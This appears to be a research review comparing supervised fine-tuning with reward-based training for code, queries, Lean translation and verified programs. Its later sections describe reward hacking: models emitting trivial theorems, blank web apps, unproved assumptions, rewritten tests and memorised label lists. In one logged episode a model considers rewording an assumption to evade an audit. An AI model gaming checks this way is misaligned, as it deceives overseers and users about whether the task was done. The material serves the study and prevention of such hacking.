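*DHRCL* reports more favourable results for partial credit. Over three runs per method on Qwen3-8B, average success was 47.9% with the pass-or-fail reward, 48.4% with plain partial credit and 49.2% with VeRPO's weights. Wang, Li and Cheng then added rewards for parsing and for running without an error, emphasising them in stages, which raised the average to 49.7%. Adding similarity to a reference solution raised it to 50.3%, but meant the reward was no longer label-free.

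Under the full method, the weak checks helped cut the share of programs that failed to parse, crashed or ran out of time from 22.5% to 13.6%. The share of correct programs rose by 5.5 points and the share that ran but gave wrong answers rose by 3.4, so a good part of the gain in validity came from programs that were still wrong.

All of these rewards depend on the quality of the tests. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 24,000 problems with verified tests and raised its average score from 25.0 to 37.0. Training on a larger synthetic collection, which had no verified solutions to build tests from, gave an average of 33.5.

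They also trained a reward model on passing and failing programs from an earlier GRPO run, and gave zero reward to any code that didn't parse. Training on the verified problems with this reward model instead of tests gave a score of 38.6, compared with 29.3 and 33.2 for two existing reward models. A learned reward can therefore replace tests during training, but this one was itself trained on programs labelled by test results.

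### Tests and program analysis together

Tests check only what someone thought to test, and static analysis can cover some of the rest. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a system called REAL. Its reward is a weighted average of the share of tests passed and a score of 1 or 0 from a static analyser. Code that doesn't run gets −1. For security, the analyser traces whether unchecked user input can reach a sensitive operation such as a database query. For maintainability, it uses MyPy, which finds missing and inconsistent type annotations in Python.

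Neither half of the reward compares the program with reference code, though the tests contain expected results. The table shows the percentage of tasks where a 7-billion-parameter model's program passed both checks. The first two datasets concern security, and the third concerns maintainability.

| Training | SecCodePLT+ | SafeSQL | APPS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 58.8 | 10.8 |
| SFT on reference solutions | 46.3 | 72.9 | 46.6 |
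| Reward from tests only | 28.7 | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Reward from analysis only | 28.7 | 63.5 | 54.1 |
| Both (REAL) | 61.6 | 85.9 | 62.0 |

Models trained on a single reward did poorly on what that reward didn't measure. On SafeSQL, training on tests alone raised the share of programs that passed the tests from 65% to 87%, but the share that the analyser classified as safe fell from 88% to 6%. Training a smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) on analysis alone had the opposite effect. On APPS+, nearly all of its programs satisfied the analyser, but only 4% passed the tests. In early experiments with a quality reward alone, models learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments.

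REAL's lead over SFT is harder to interpret, because the analyser that provided REAL's training reward also graded both methods. On SecCodePLT+, the SFT models' code passed the analyser 51% of the time at all three model sizes. This suggests that about half of the reference solutions also fail the analyser, in which case a model that imitated them perfectly would score no better.

Tests give a fairer comparison, and their results are mixed. At 7 billion parameters, the model passed the tests more often after SFT on SecCodePLT+ (87% vs. 76%), but more often after REAL on SafeSQL (86% vs. 81%) and APPS+ (67% vs. 53%). SFT lowered the model's pass rate on APPS+ from 59% to 53%.

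### A language with few examples to imitate

SFT should be weakest where examples are scarce. There is little public code in Prolog, a language in which a program states facts and rules and an interpreter derives the answer. Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Code*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models to solve GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by writing Prolog programs.

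The reward used GSM8K's known answers but needed no reference programs. A program earned 1 if its result matched the known answer, −1 if the result was wrong, −0.5 if the code failed to run and −0.1 if it timed out or returned nothing. The reward therefore favored broken code over working code that was likely to give a wrong result. Correct formatting could add up to 1.6, more than the reward for a correct result.

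The table shows the share of problems that at least one of four programs solved, for the 7-billion-parameter model after 1,500 steps.

| Training | No example in the prompt (%) | One example in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 81.4 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| The same, with a reward for reasoning of about 90 to 130 tokens | 78.0 | 85.6 |
| The same, without the KL penalty | 88.2 | 89.3 |

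Standard GRPO made the model worse when the prompt contained an example, and the model's outputs became shorter during training. The two changes reversed this. The improvement carried over to harder variants of the problems, where success without an example rose from 29.8% to 67.3%. The same method also worked for Lisp, another language with little public code.

Adding one example to the prompt raised the untrained model's score from 63.7% to 81.4%, so many of its earlier failures may have come from not knowing Prolog's conventions and the required layout. Some of the trained models, mostly smaller ones, worked out numbers themselves and wrote them into the program instead of encoding the calculation. Such programs can still earn the reward, because it depends only on the result.

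Pennino and colleagues also compare their model with an earlier one that was trained with SFT on Prolog and scored 72%. The earlier model was built on Mistral 7B, and the untrained Qwen model given one example already beat it, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two training methods.

### Reference queries against execution

Database queries allow a closer comparison, because the datasets usually contain both a reference query and its result. For published systems on BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases, the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) lists scores from 62.0% for SFT to 73.5% for training on rewards. These scores come from different test sets and show only a broad trend, according to the survey. *ReToolSQL* (2026) compares SFT, reinforcement learning and the two in sequence under one protocol. Reinforcement learning alone reached 73.7% on BIRD. *ReToolSQL* concludes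 that SFT helps more with hard questions, while reinforcement learning makes a single attempt more reliable. However, its SFT data were filtered outputs from a teacher and from the model itself, not reference queries.

The most direct comparison uses SPARQL, a query language for databases that store facts as a network of linked entities. In *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Pfeifer, Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 7,000 questions about computer science publications, making one pass with each method. SFT used the reference queries, while GRPO used a reward based mainly on comparing the results of the model's query with the correct results. About a fifth of the test questions followed templates absent from training.

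| Training | All questions (%) | New templates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 |
| SFT on reference queries | 69 | 40 |
| GRPO on query results | 47 | 53 |
| The same, with a reward for resembling the reference query | 44 | 48 |

SFT was far more accurate than GRPO overall but less accurate on new templates. The figures imply that SFT answered about 76% of questions with familiar templates correctly, compared with 46% for GRPO. GRPO did slightly better on new templates than on familiar ones, so the new ones were probably not harder. SFT's fall from 76% to 40% therefore seems to reflect dependence on the patterns it had copied. The last row also fits the argument from many valid answers, since rewarding similarity to one reference query lowered accuracy. However, each result comes from a single run, so a difference of three to five points is weak evidence.

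A weak starting model may explain part of GRPO's low overall score. With four samples per question and a 7% success rate, many groups would have contained no correct query. *SO-Bench* (2025) suggests a similar reason for its JSON results, where a 3-billion-parameter model seemed to learn less from its own samples than from stronger models' outputs.

Even this comparison changes more than the training signal. Pfeifer and colleagues updated all the weights with GRPO but only small added modules with SFT, and the GRPO model reasoned before answering while the SFT model did not. One pass over the questions also takes far longer with GRPO, about 30 hours, most of it spent executing queries. The GRPO reward still depended on labels, because the correct results came from running the reference queries.

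Ouyang and colleagues did use label-free rewards, but they started every run from a model already trained with SFT and did not compare the results with further SFT. None of these studies compares SFT with a label-free reward using the same starting model, prompts and amount of computation. They therefore give better evidence about which checks to use than about whether a check should replace examples.

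## Evidence from formal mathematics and verified software

Two studies in these fields compare SFT with a reward that needs no reference output. In one, models translate mathematics into Lean. In the other, they write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a specification. Both comparisons change more than the training signal, which affects how the results can be interpreted.

### Translating textbook mathematics

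*FormaRL* rewards a translation only if it compiles and a language model then judges that it matches the English. Huang and colleagues tested their models on unfamiliar material, using 1,000 problems from uproof, a set of 5,273 proof problems they collected from 14 undergraduate textbooks.

They trained one of their models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, directly with reinforcement learning, using four samples per sentence and three passes over the 859 sentences. The other, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, almost never produced a usable translation at first, so they trained it briefly with SFT on 1,000 pairs before reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of uproof problems for which a translation compiled and the share for which it passed both stages.

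| Model and training | Compiles, 1 attempt (%) | Passes both, 1 attempt (%) | Compiles, 16 attempts (%) | Passes both, 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, none | 3.7 | 2.4 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, SFT on 25,200 pairs | 20.4 | 7.5 | 63.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, reward on 859 sentences | 18.6 | 9.6 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math, SFT on 25,200 pairs | 21.2 | 7.8 | 66.4 | 22.5 |
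| DeepSeek-Math, short SFT, then reward | 14.4 | 8.6 | 57.7 | 27.2 |

On a single attempt, the SFT models' Lean compiled more often, but the models trained on the reward did better on meaning. Among Qwen2.5-Coder's statements that compiled, the judge accepted 52% after reinforcement learning and 37% after SFT. The overall lead of 2.1 points on one attempt is weak evidence by itself, because it is less than two standard errors with 1,000 test problems. The lead of 12.4 points with 16 attempts is far too large to be chance.

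To compute the figures for 16 attempts, Huang and colleagues show the judge only the first output that compiles. The usual pass@16 would count a problem as solved if the judge accepted any of the 16 outputs. They avoid it because each additional judgment is another chance to accept a wrong translation. A judge that rejects a wrong translation 80% of the time will reject eight in a row only about 17% of the time.

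The training data differed in subject as well as in kind. Lean Workbook, the source of the 25,200 pairs, consists mostly of contest problems. Of the 859 sentences, 371 came from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, and 488 from miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-level competition problems. The model trained on the reward had therefore practised on the kind of mathematics in the test, while the SFT model mostly had not. SFT on the reference translations that existed for all 859 sentences would have separated the effect of the training signal from that of the subject.

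Lean Workbook's translations are also machine-written. Lean Workbook trained a translator, ran it on problems from the web, and filtered the results with a two-stage check that Huang and colleagues adapted for their reward. Both methods therefore depended on much the same check, but SFT used it once, to build a dataset, while reinforcement learning used it on every new output.

### Removing half of the check

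Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each half of the reward alone and tested the results on ProofNet. When rewarded only for compiling, the model soon gave the same trivial statement for every problem. For an exercise about complex functions, it wrote a theorem with a relevant-sounding name that stated only `False`. Every output compiled because `sorry` stands in for the proof, but the judge accepted none.

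With only the judge, the model copied English from the problem into its answer. The judge accepted 74.7% of these outputs, although it was instructed to reject anything in a strange format, and only 0.3% compiled. No output passed both stages with either reward alone. The compiler doesn't check whether an output matches the exercise, and the judge doesn't reliably check whether it is Lean, so neither works as a reward on its own.

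A model trained with the full reward can still make subtler errors. The exercise asks for a proof that a complex function $f$ is constant if it is differentiable and its imaginary part is constant. Huang and colleagues print a translation by the model trained on both halves, whose second assumption requires only that $f(z)$ and $f(w)$ have the same imaginary part whenever $f(z) = f(w)$. That is true of every function, so the translation has lost the assumption that the imaginary part is constant, which the exercise depends on.

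### How reliable the judge is

To measure the judge's errors, Huang and colleagues gave it reference translations, which it should accept, and versions that a language model had deliberately altered, which it should reject. They used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge in training and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the test scores.

| Judge | miniF2F: correct accepted (%) | miniF2F: altered rejected (%) | ProofNet: correct accepted (%) | ProofNet: altered rejected (%) |
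|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (training) | 88.5 | 98.6 | 76.8 | 93.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (testing) | 87.3 | 92.2 | 78.6 | 79.7 |

On undergraduate mathematics, the judge that produces the test scores accepts one in five altered translations. The factor $J$ measures how much of the difference between correct and incorrect outputs remains after a checker's errors. On ProofNet, $J$ is 0.58 for this judge and 0.70 for the training judge.

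Human reviewers accepted fewer outputs than the test judge but ranked the systems in the same order. They examined about 100 compiling outputs from each of two systems: Qwen2.5-Coder after reinforcement learning, and RAutoformalizer, the existing translator trained on 243,000 pairs. They accepted 38.8% of the outputs from Qwen2.5-Coder and 25.0% from RAutoformalizer, compared with the test judge's 50.4% and 37.4%. The judge's acceptance rate was too high by about 12 points for both systems, so reinforcement learning had apparently not taught the model to exploit the judge. The reviewers did not examine the SFT version of Qwen2.5-Coder, so the comparison between the two training methods relies on the automatic judge.

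Results with other judges are also evidence against reward hacking, but they show a smaller advantage for the trained model. DeepSeek-Math after reinforcement learning beat RAutoformalizer on uproof by 8.6% to 6.2% according to the test judge, 5.8% to 4.7% according to GPT-4o, and 5.4% to 5.1% according to DeepSeek-V3. If the model had learned during training which errors DeepSeek-V3 misses, it should have scored highest with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, but it scored lowest. However, the 0.3-point difference with that judge, on 1,000 problems, is too small to count as a lead.

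The choice of training judge also affects the results. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder with the smaller judge, more of its outputs compiled (28.5% instead of 18.6%), but the judge accepted a smaller share of those that did (41% instead of 52%). With 16 attempts, the result was 31.3%, still well above SFT's 21.2%, though here the same model graded both the training and the test.

A later paper, *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026), replaces the yes-or-no judge with a score for *cycle consistency*, which measures how closely a sentence matches the original after translation into Lean and back. A 2-billion-parameter model averaged 0.669 on 700 held-out problems after GRPO, compared with 0.513 and 0.519 after two versions of SFT. A 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.585 after SFT. The GRPO model was slightly worse than the small SFT models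 at predicting the reference translations, with a loss of 0.691 against 0.680 and 0.640. This fits the argument from many valid answers, since a good translation need not resemble the reference. However, the test favours the GRPO model because only that model was trained for cycle consistency.

### Programs that come with proofs

A program verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input, so it leaves none of the gaps that a test suite leaves. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models on the output of two such verifiers: Dafny, which has its own programming language, and Nagini, which works on Python. A specification in Dafny looks like this:

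```
method FirstIndex(s: seq<int>, v: int) returns (n: int)
  ensures 0 <= n <= |s|
  ensures n < |s| ==> s[n] == v
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> s[j] != v
```

The method takes a sequence `s` and a value `v` and returns a number `n`. The `ensures` lines are *postconditions*, which must hold when the method returns. Together they require `n` to be the first position of `v` in `s`, or the length of `s` if `v` does not occur.

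An ordinary loop can find that position, but the verifier usually can't infer what remains true while the loop runs. The programmer therefore has to add a *loop invariant*, here "`v` does not occur before position `n`", and the verifier checks that it holds at the start and after every pass. Invariants and similar hints are called proof annotations. The verifier turns the program, specification and annotations into *proof obligations*, separate claims that an automatic solver tries to prove. The verifier then reports the kind and location of each obligation that fails.

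Ma and colleagues set two tasks. In annotation repair, the model receives a specification and correct code and writes the annotations. In code generation, it receives only the specification and writes both the code and the annotations. The model has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read the errors, execute the program and submit, and its best submission counts. The tasks came from DafnyBench, a collection of mostly short Dafny programs written by people, and from SWE-Proof, whose specifications describe the behaviour required by real bug fixes in Python projects.

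### Scoring an incomplete proof

The reward gives partial credit through an *obligation ratio*. Ma and colleagues sort obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as staying within the bounds of an array), loop invariants and termination. Before training, they count the obligations $N_c$ that each task leaves open in category $c$. If a submission has $e_c$ failures in that category, the ratio is

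$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\, N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

where the sums cover only categories that the task uses. For code generation, the weight $w_c$ is 1 for postconditions, 0.5 for preconditions and safety, and 0.25 for invariants and termination. The counts come from the specification alone, so this reward needs no reference program. Fixing them in advance also stops a model from earning credit for trivial invariants of its own.

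Suppose the three postconditions of `FirstIndex` are the only obligations counted. A program that returns the length of `s` without looking at its contents satisfies the first two, so $\Omega$ is 2/3. If the task also had one safety obligation, which the program met, $\Omega$ would be $(1 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times 1)/1.5 = 0.78$. A real search loop that lacks the invariant for the third postcondition would score no higher, although it needs only one more line to be complete. Partial credit therefore measures how much the verifier could prove, which can be a poor guide to how close the program is to being finished.

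Full verification earns a bonus of 2, so complete proofs score well above incomplete ones. Two further checks, together called the audit, can override the verifier's result. One extracts the specification from the submission and compares it with the original, because a weaker specification is easier to meet. The other searches for commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. Apart from small deductions for wasted turns, the possible scores are as follows.

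| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verifies honestly | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies after changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes something it should prove | −2 or lower |

Before training, between 10% and 45% of DafnyBench submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size. By the end of training, the rate for the largest model was close to zero. In one logged episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy, and the model completed the proof with an unproved assumption. The verifier accepted the program, but the audit rejected it. The model's reasoning on the next turn included whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit. The audit checks for assumptions using a list of forbidden constructs, so it can miss any that are not on the list.

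### When SFT lowers the score

Ma and colleagues compared training methods on DafnyBench with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model. For code generation, their main version adds a frozen copy of the model that they had trained to repair annotations. This helper rewrites the annotations in each submission, and the better of the original and the rewrite counts. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks that the model completed and that both the verifier and the audit accepted.

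| Training | Annotation repair (%) | Code generation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| SFT on reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Reward of 1 or 0 (with helper for code) | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Graded reward, no helper | 76.7 | 88.7 |
| Graded reward, with helper | not applicable | 93.5 |

SFT made the model worse. The most likely reason is a difference in format. The SFT examples were finished programs written in a single turn, while the test allowed 20 turns with a verifier. The examples contained no error messages or corrections, so training on them could have weakened the model's ability to use error messages and correct its programs.

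Reinforcement learning trained the model directly to repair failed submissions. Of the held-out episodes with a failed first submission, 38% still ended in a verified program early in the code-generation run, and 54% did late in the run. The success rate of first submissions also rose, from 53% to 67%. A fairer SFT baseline would have imitated successful multi-turn transcripts, including the failed attempts and the repairs. Such transcripts would have been easy to collect, since the untrained model already completed two thirds of the tasks. The 53.2% result is therefore evidence against SFT on polished solutions for a task that depends on revision, but it is little evidence about SFT in general.

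Ma and colleagues evaluated each training run on the held-out tasks every five steps and reported the checkpoint with the best score. This adds another bias, because each reported score is partly luck. The selection does not explain why SFT scored below the untrained model, since it raised SFT's score too. But luck could account for much of the gap between 88.7% and 93.5%, which is only six of 124 programs.

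The helper also complicates the claim that the reward is label-free. It was trained on the reference code with the annotations removed, and part of its reward came from *hidden probes*, annotations from the reference proof that the verifier tried to derive from the model's own annotations. The probes probably had little influence, because Ma and colleagues discarded every annotation that the verifier could prove unaided, and most tasks had no probes left. Still, the version without a helper is the cleaner test of a label-free reward. It scored 88.7%, 22 programs more than the pass-or-fail reward achieved with a helper.

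Most of that difference seems to come from partial credit. Ma and colleagues point out that a model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward when every attempt in a group fails, but this doesn't explain all of their results. The untrained model succeeded about equally often on code generation and annotation repair, yet the graded reward beat the pass-or-fail reward by only two programs on annotation repair. Code generation may have had more problems that the model never solved at first. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, partial credit based on ordinary tests did not clearly improve the final success rate, so its value seems to depend on the task and on what the credit measures.

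The effect of model size differed between the two DafnyBench tasks. With the graded reward, models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters gained more than the largest model, which has 35 billion, on annotation repair (12 to 25 points, compared with 9) but less on code generation (8 to 13 points, compared with 27). The largest model also improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on Rust programs, which were checked by a verifier not used in training. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, completed 97.6% of the DafnyBench code tasks and 95.4% of the repairs.

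The largest gains were on SWE-Proof, where annotation repair rose from 3.1% to 68.8% and code generation rose from 56.3% to 100%, or 87.5% without the helper. These percentages do not fit the held-out sets of 58 and 109 tasks that the paper describes. They all match whole numbers out of 32, so the perfect score probably comes from a smaller sample. The rise from 3.1% is still good evidence that partial credit can start learning when almost no attempts pass verification.

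A proof covers only what the specification describes. In SWE-Proof, the verified program is a small model of the required behaviour, separate from the project's code. In a further experiment, the language model also had to repair the real project, and the project's hidden tests contributed to its reward. With the helper, the share of repairs that passed those tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. At that point, 87.2% of the accompanying programs passed verification, so in at least one episode in seven the language model proved its program correct but failed to fix the bug. Without the helper, the share of successful repairs showed no clear upward trend.

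### Human proofs and machine-made statements

In theorem proving, Lean's kernel can supply the whole reward, so training needs neither a language model as judge nor a reference proof. AlphaProof made this approach famous at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved three of the five non-geometry problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they reached a silver medallist's score. Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of computation.

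In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained AlphaProof. AlphaProof builds a proof from *tactics*, commands that each change what remains to be proved, for example by splitting a goal into cases. A 3-billion-parameter network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search procedure tries the suggestions in Lean and explores the most promising branches.

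After general training on code and mathematics, the network went through SFT on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. This stage taught it Lean's syntax and the habits of expert users. It took about 10 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), compared with about 80,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. Hubert and colleagues still drew 10% of the training examples from Mathlib during reinforcement learning.

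The statements to prove came from a separate translation system, which turned about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. This required about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the reinforcement learning itself. Experts formalized about 2,500 problems by hand to train the translator, and later rounds expanded the training set to about 70,000 examples. On 50 Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60% of the time.

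Mistranslated statements were usable even when they were false, because AlphaProof was randomly told to prove or disprove each statement, and the network learned from valid disproofs as well as proofs.

AlphaProof uses a form of reinforcement learning whose updates are similar to SFT. Hubert and colleagues discard the network's failed proof attempts and train it to predict the tactics in its successful ones, with the same log loss that SFT uses. Most of the training text is the network's own output, which Lean has checked. During this training, scores on three sets of unseen problems rose steadily from the level that SFT had reached. The final system solved 96.3% of miniF2F problems, using two minutes on one TPU for each.

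### Open provers in 2026

Kripner and Straka (2026) rebuilt this design on a small budget in *NanoProof* and released the data and code for each stage. Their SFT stage used 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and reinforcement learning used 96,967 machine-translated statements without proofs. They consider the SFT stage necessary because producing valid and varied tactics is hard in itself. After 45 hours of reinforcement learning, three separate runs averaged 51.3% on miniF2F's validation problems and differed by less than half a percentage point. Most results in this field come from one run, so this is unusually good evidence of stability.

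Before the model learns from a proof it found itself, the system may rename the assumptions and change their order, so that the model doesn't learn to depend on these arbitrary choices. The system also removes steps that the proof doesn't need. In one run, it could shorten 59% of the proofs longer than one step, so proofs that pass the check can still contain unnecessary steps.

For provers that have already had extensive SFT, a pass-or-fail reward may add little. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) applied GRPO to two such provers. GRPO raised one prover's pass@64 on miniF2F by 1.2 points, while a version that also used Lean's checks of individual tactics raised it by 2.5. With GRPO, the other prover did not improve on ProofNet and sometimes scored below the SFT model. Similarly, in *FormaRL*, training RAutoformalizer further with reinforcement learning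 raised its success rate on uproof from 6.2% to 11.9% with one attempt, but only from 24.4% to 25.7% with 16.

Some of the strong scores of 2026 come from SFT. In *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model solved 92.6% of miniF2F's test problems after SFT, with eight attempts each, and 22.3% of PutnamBench, a set of problems from a hard undergraduate competition. *OProver* (2026) reports 93.3% and 11.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model that had 32 attempts and could revise its proofs using compiler errors. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) used both training methods on a 560-billion-parameter model, which solved 97.1% of miniF2F with 72 attempts and 41.5% of PutnamBench with up to 220. These systems vary too much in size, tools and number of attempts for the differences in their scores to be credited to the training method.

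These developers needed safeguards beyond Lean's kernel. Kripner and Straka found that the program they used to communicate with Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they verify every finished proof again as a separate file. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* compares the theorem in each submission with the original, much as Ma and colleagues' audit compares specifications, and *daVinci-Prover* rejects proofs that introduce new axioms.

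In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, specialised models wrote statements, proof outlines and proofs for the SFT data, and the developers kept those that passed Lean and other checks. For harder problems, the data include transcripts in which a model submits a proof, receives Lean's errors and tries again. After a first round of SFT, the new model produced the next set of transcripts, and the developers repeated the cycle of SFT and reinforcement learning several times. Training on these transcripts teaches a model to repair its mistakes, which training on the finished programs in Ma and colleagues' baseline could not do.

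## Outputs that pass the check but are not what was asked

A theorem prover can earn the same reward by proving an easier theorem than the one it was given, so developers compare each submitted theorem with the original. Any checker that is not perfectly sound accepts some incorrect outputs, and reward hacking means gaining reward from them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as getting a reward of 1 from the check used in training when an exact check of the original task gives 0.

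This definition does not depend on intent. A program that rewrites its own tests counts as a hack, and so does an honest attempt with a bug that the tests miss. Some researchers use the term only for the first kind, and training can affect the two very differently.

### Why training finds the gap

Suppose a model writes eight outputs for a hard prompt. One is a trivial output that the checker always accepts. The other seven are honest attempts, and one of them passes. The mean reward is 0.25, and GRPO gives these advantages:

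| Kind of output | Number | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Honest, passes | 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Honest, fails | 6 | −0.58 | −3.46 |

Trivial outputs gain 1.73 in total and honest ones lose 1.73, even though one honest attempt succeeded. This follows from GRPO's objective, because trivial outputs always pass and honest ones pass one time in seven.

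The size of this push depends on two quantities. Let $q$ be the share of outputs that are trivial and $s$ the share of honest attempts that pass. Treating the trivial outputs as one option, the expected-reward step on its logit is

$$q\,(1 - J) = q\,(1-q)(1-s)$$

where $J$ is the overall pass rate. The step is zero if the model never writes the trivial output, and it is largest when half of the outputs are trivial, so a rare hack spreads slowly at first and then faster. The factor $1-s$ makes the push strongest where honest attempts rarely succeed.

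Once every output in a group is trivial, GRPO has no signal to return the model to nontrivial outputs. In Gupta and Joshi's experiment on mathematics problems with a language model as judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed. The models had mostly settled on empty answers within about 170 steps.

Hacking can appear even without training, if someone picks the output with the highest score. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) tested this with tiny programs built from six arithmetic instructions. One checker ran each program and counted how many of eight expected results it produced. The other was a statistical model that predicted this score from the instructions in the program. Choosing the best of 2,048 candidates by running them raised the true score from 0.08 to 0.83. When the statistical model chose, the predicted score kept rising with more candidates, but the true score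 peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. More candidates meant more chances to include one that the statistical model overrated. In a much larger set of programs, the true score levelled off instead of falling.

### What the hacks exploit

Hacks differ in which part of the task the checker fails to examine.

| What the model does | What the checker does not examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
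| Submits something empty or irrelevant | whether the output does the task | a web app that shows a blank page |
| Weakens the question | whether the question is still the original | a puzzle with its target number changed |
| Assumes what it should prove | whether every claim has a proof | a verified program with an unproved assumption |
| Changes the test | whether the test is still the original | a test function that always returns `True` |
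| Lists the expected results | whether the answer works on other cases | a list of labels in place of a rule |

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that ask for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Their checker tested only whether the answer gave the right direction for each train shown, so a model could pass by listing each train's direction instead of stating a rule. GPT-5 and Olmo3, which were trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), did this, while models trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o, did not.

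Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of empty output in *BoT-GRPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to turn requests in ordinary language into small web apps written in React, a JavaScript library for building web pages. In one run, the reward came only from the compiler and ESLint, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in JavaScript. On unseen requests, the share of apps that compiled rose to about 74%, but their quality, as judged from screenshots, stopped improving.

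Many of the apps showed a blank page. For a "Crop Rotation Planner", the model wrote a heading, two labelled input boxes, and a button whose code turned into repeated words. Two pieces of text in the printed code lack a closing quotation mark, an error that a standard React compiler should reject. The build step was therefore probably more lenient, and the model may have exploited that leniency as well as the lack of any check that the app did what was asked.

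Yang and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a language model that read the code and scored it from 0 to 10, partly on whether it did what the user asked. Quality then improved along with the compile rate. They trained only once with each version of the reward, but the failure matches what happened in *FormaRL*, where a model rewarded only for output that compiled gave the same empty theorem for every problem.

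### Random errors and systematic errors

Random checker errors do far less harm, because every incorrect output has the same chance of passing and no particular mistake earns more than another. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, analyses an idealised version of GRPO with such errors. The direction of learning depends only on $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, the factor by which false positives and false negatives scale the training signal. If the factor is positive, incorrect outputs die out, and the errors mainly slow this down. If it is zero, nothing improves, and if it is negative, incorrect outputs take over.

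Slower learning still matters when training time is limited. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues' models scored about 15 or 16 on programming tasks when this factor was 0.3, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Developers who know the error rates can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections. The *backward* correction changes the reward so that it is right on average. The standard formula for this is

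$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

If 10% of incorrect outputs pass and 20% of correct ones fail, the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a failure, so that correct outputs average 1 and incorrect ones average 0. GRPO would cancel this rescaling when it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the correction has to come after that step.

The *forward* correction reweights the update and needs only the false-negative rate. Cai and colleagues estimate that rate during training by having a small language model recheck some rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false rejections were artificial. With real checkers, the two corrections added only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

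Neither correction can stop a hack, because both use average error rates. A blank page that always passes has a false-positive rate of 100%, even if the average over all incorrect outputs is 0.1%. The backward correction gives every passing output the same new reward, so the blank page still gets as much reward as a working app.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers, which can be checked exactly, and added faults to the checker. With the exact checker, success rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result.

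When the checker systematically rejected correct answers, the main effect was again a delay in learning. With a checker that rejected everything written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other model added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

Training did lasting damage when the checker systematically accepted wrong answers. In one experiment, the checker accepted any output that contained the word "Certainly", and the models learned to begin with it. Most of their arithmetic remained correct, but their accuracy stopped rising because they earned full reward whether or not the answer was right. When the accepted word was "python", the models wrote Python code they could not run and made up its result, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero.

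Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to a trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would receive from an exact checker. Common triggers tended to stop progress if their conditional advantage was positive and caused collapse if it was negative. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared, because correct outputs without them received higher rewards.

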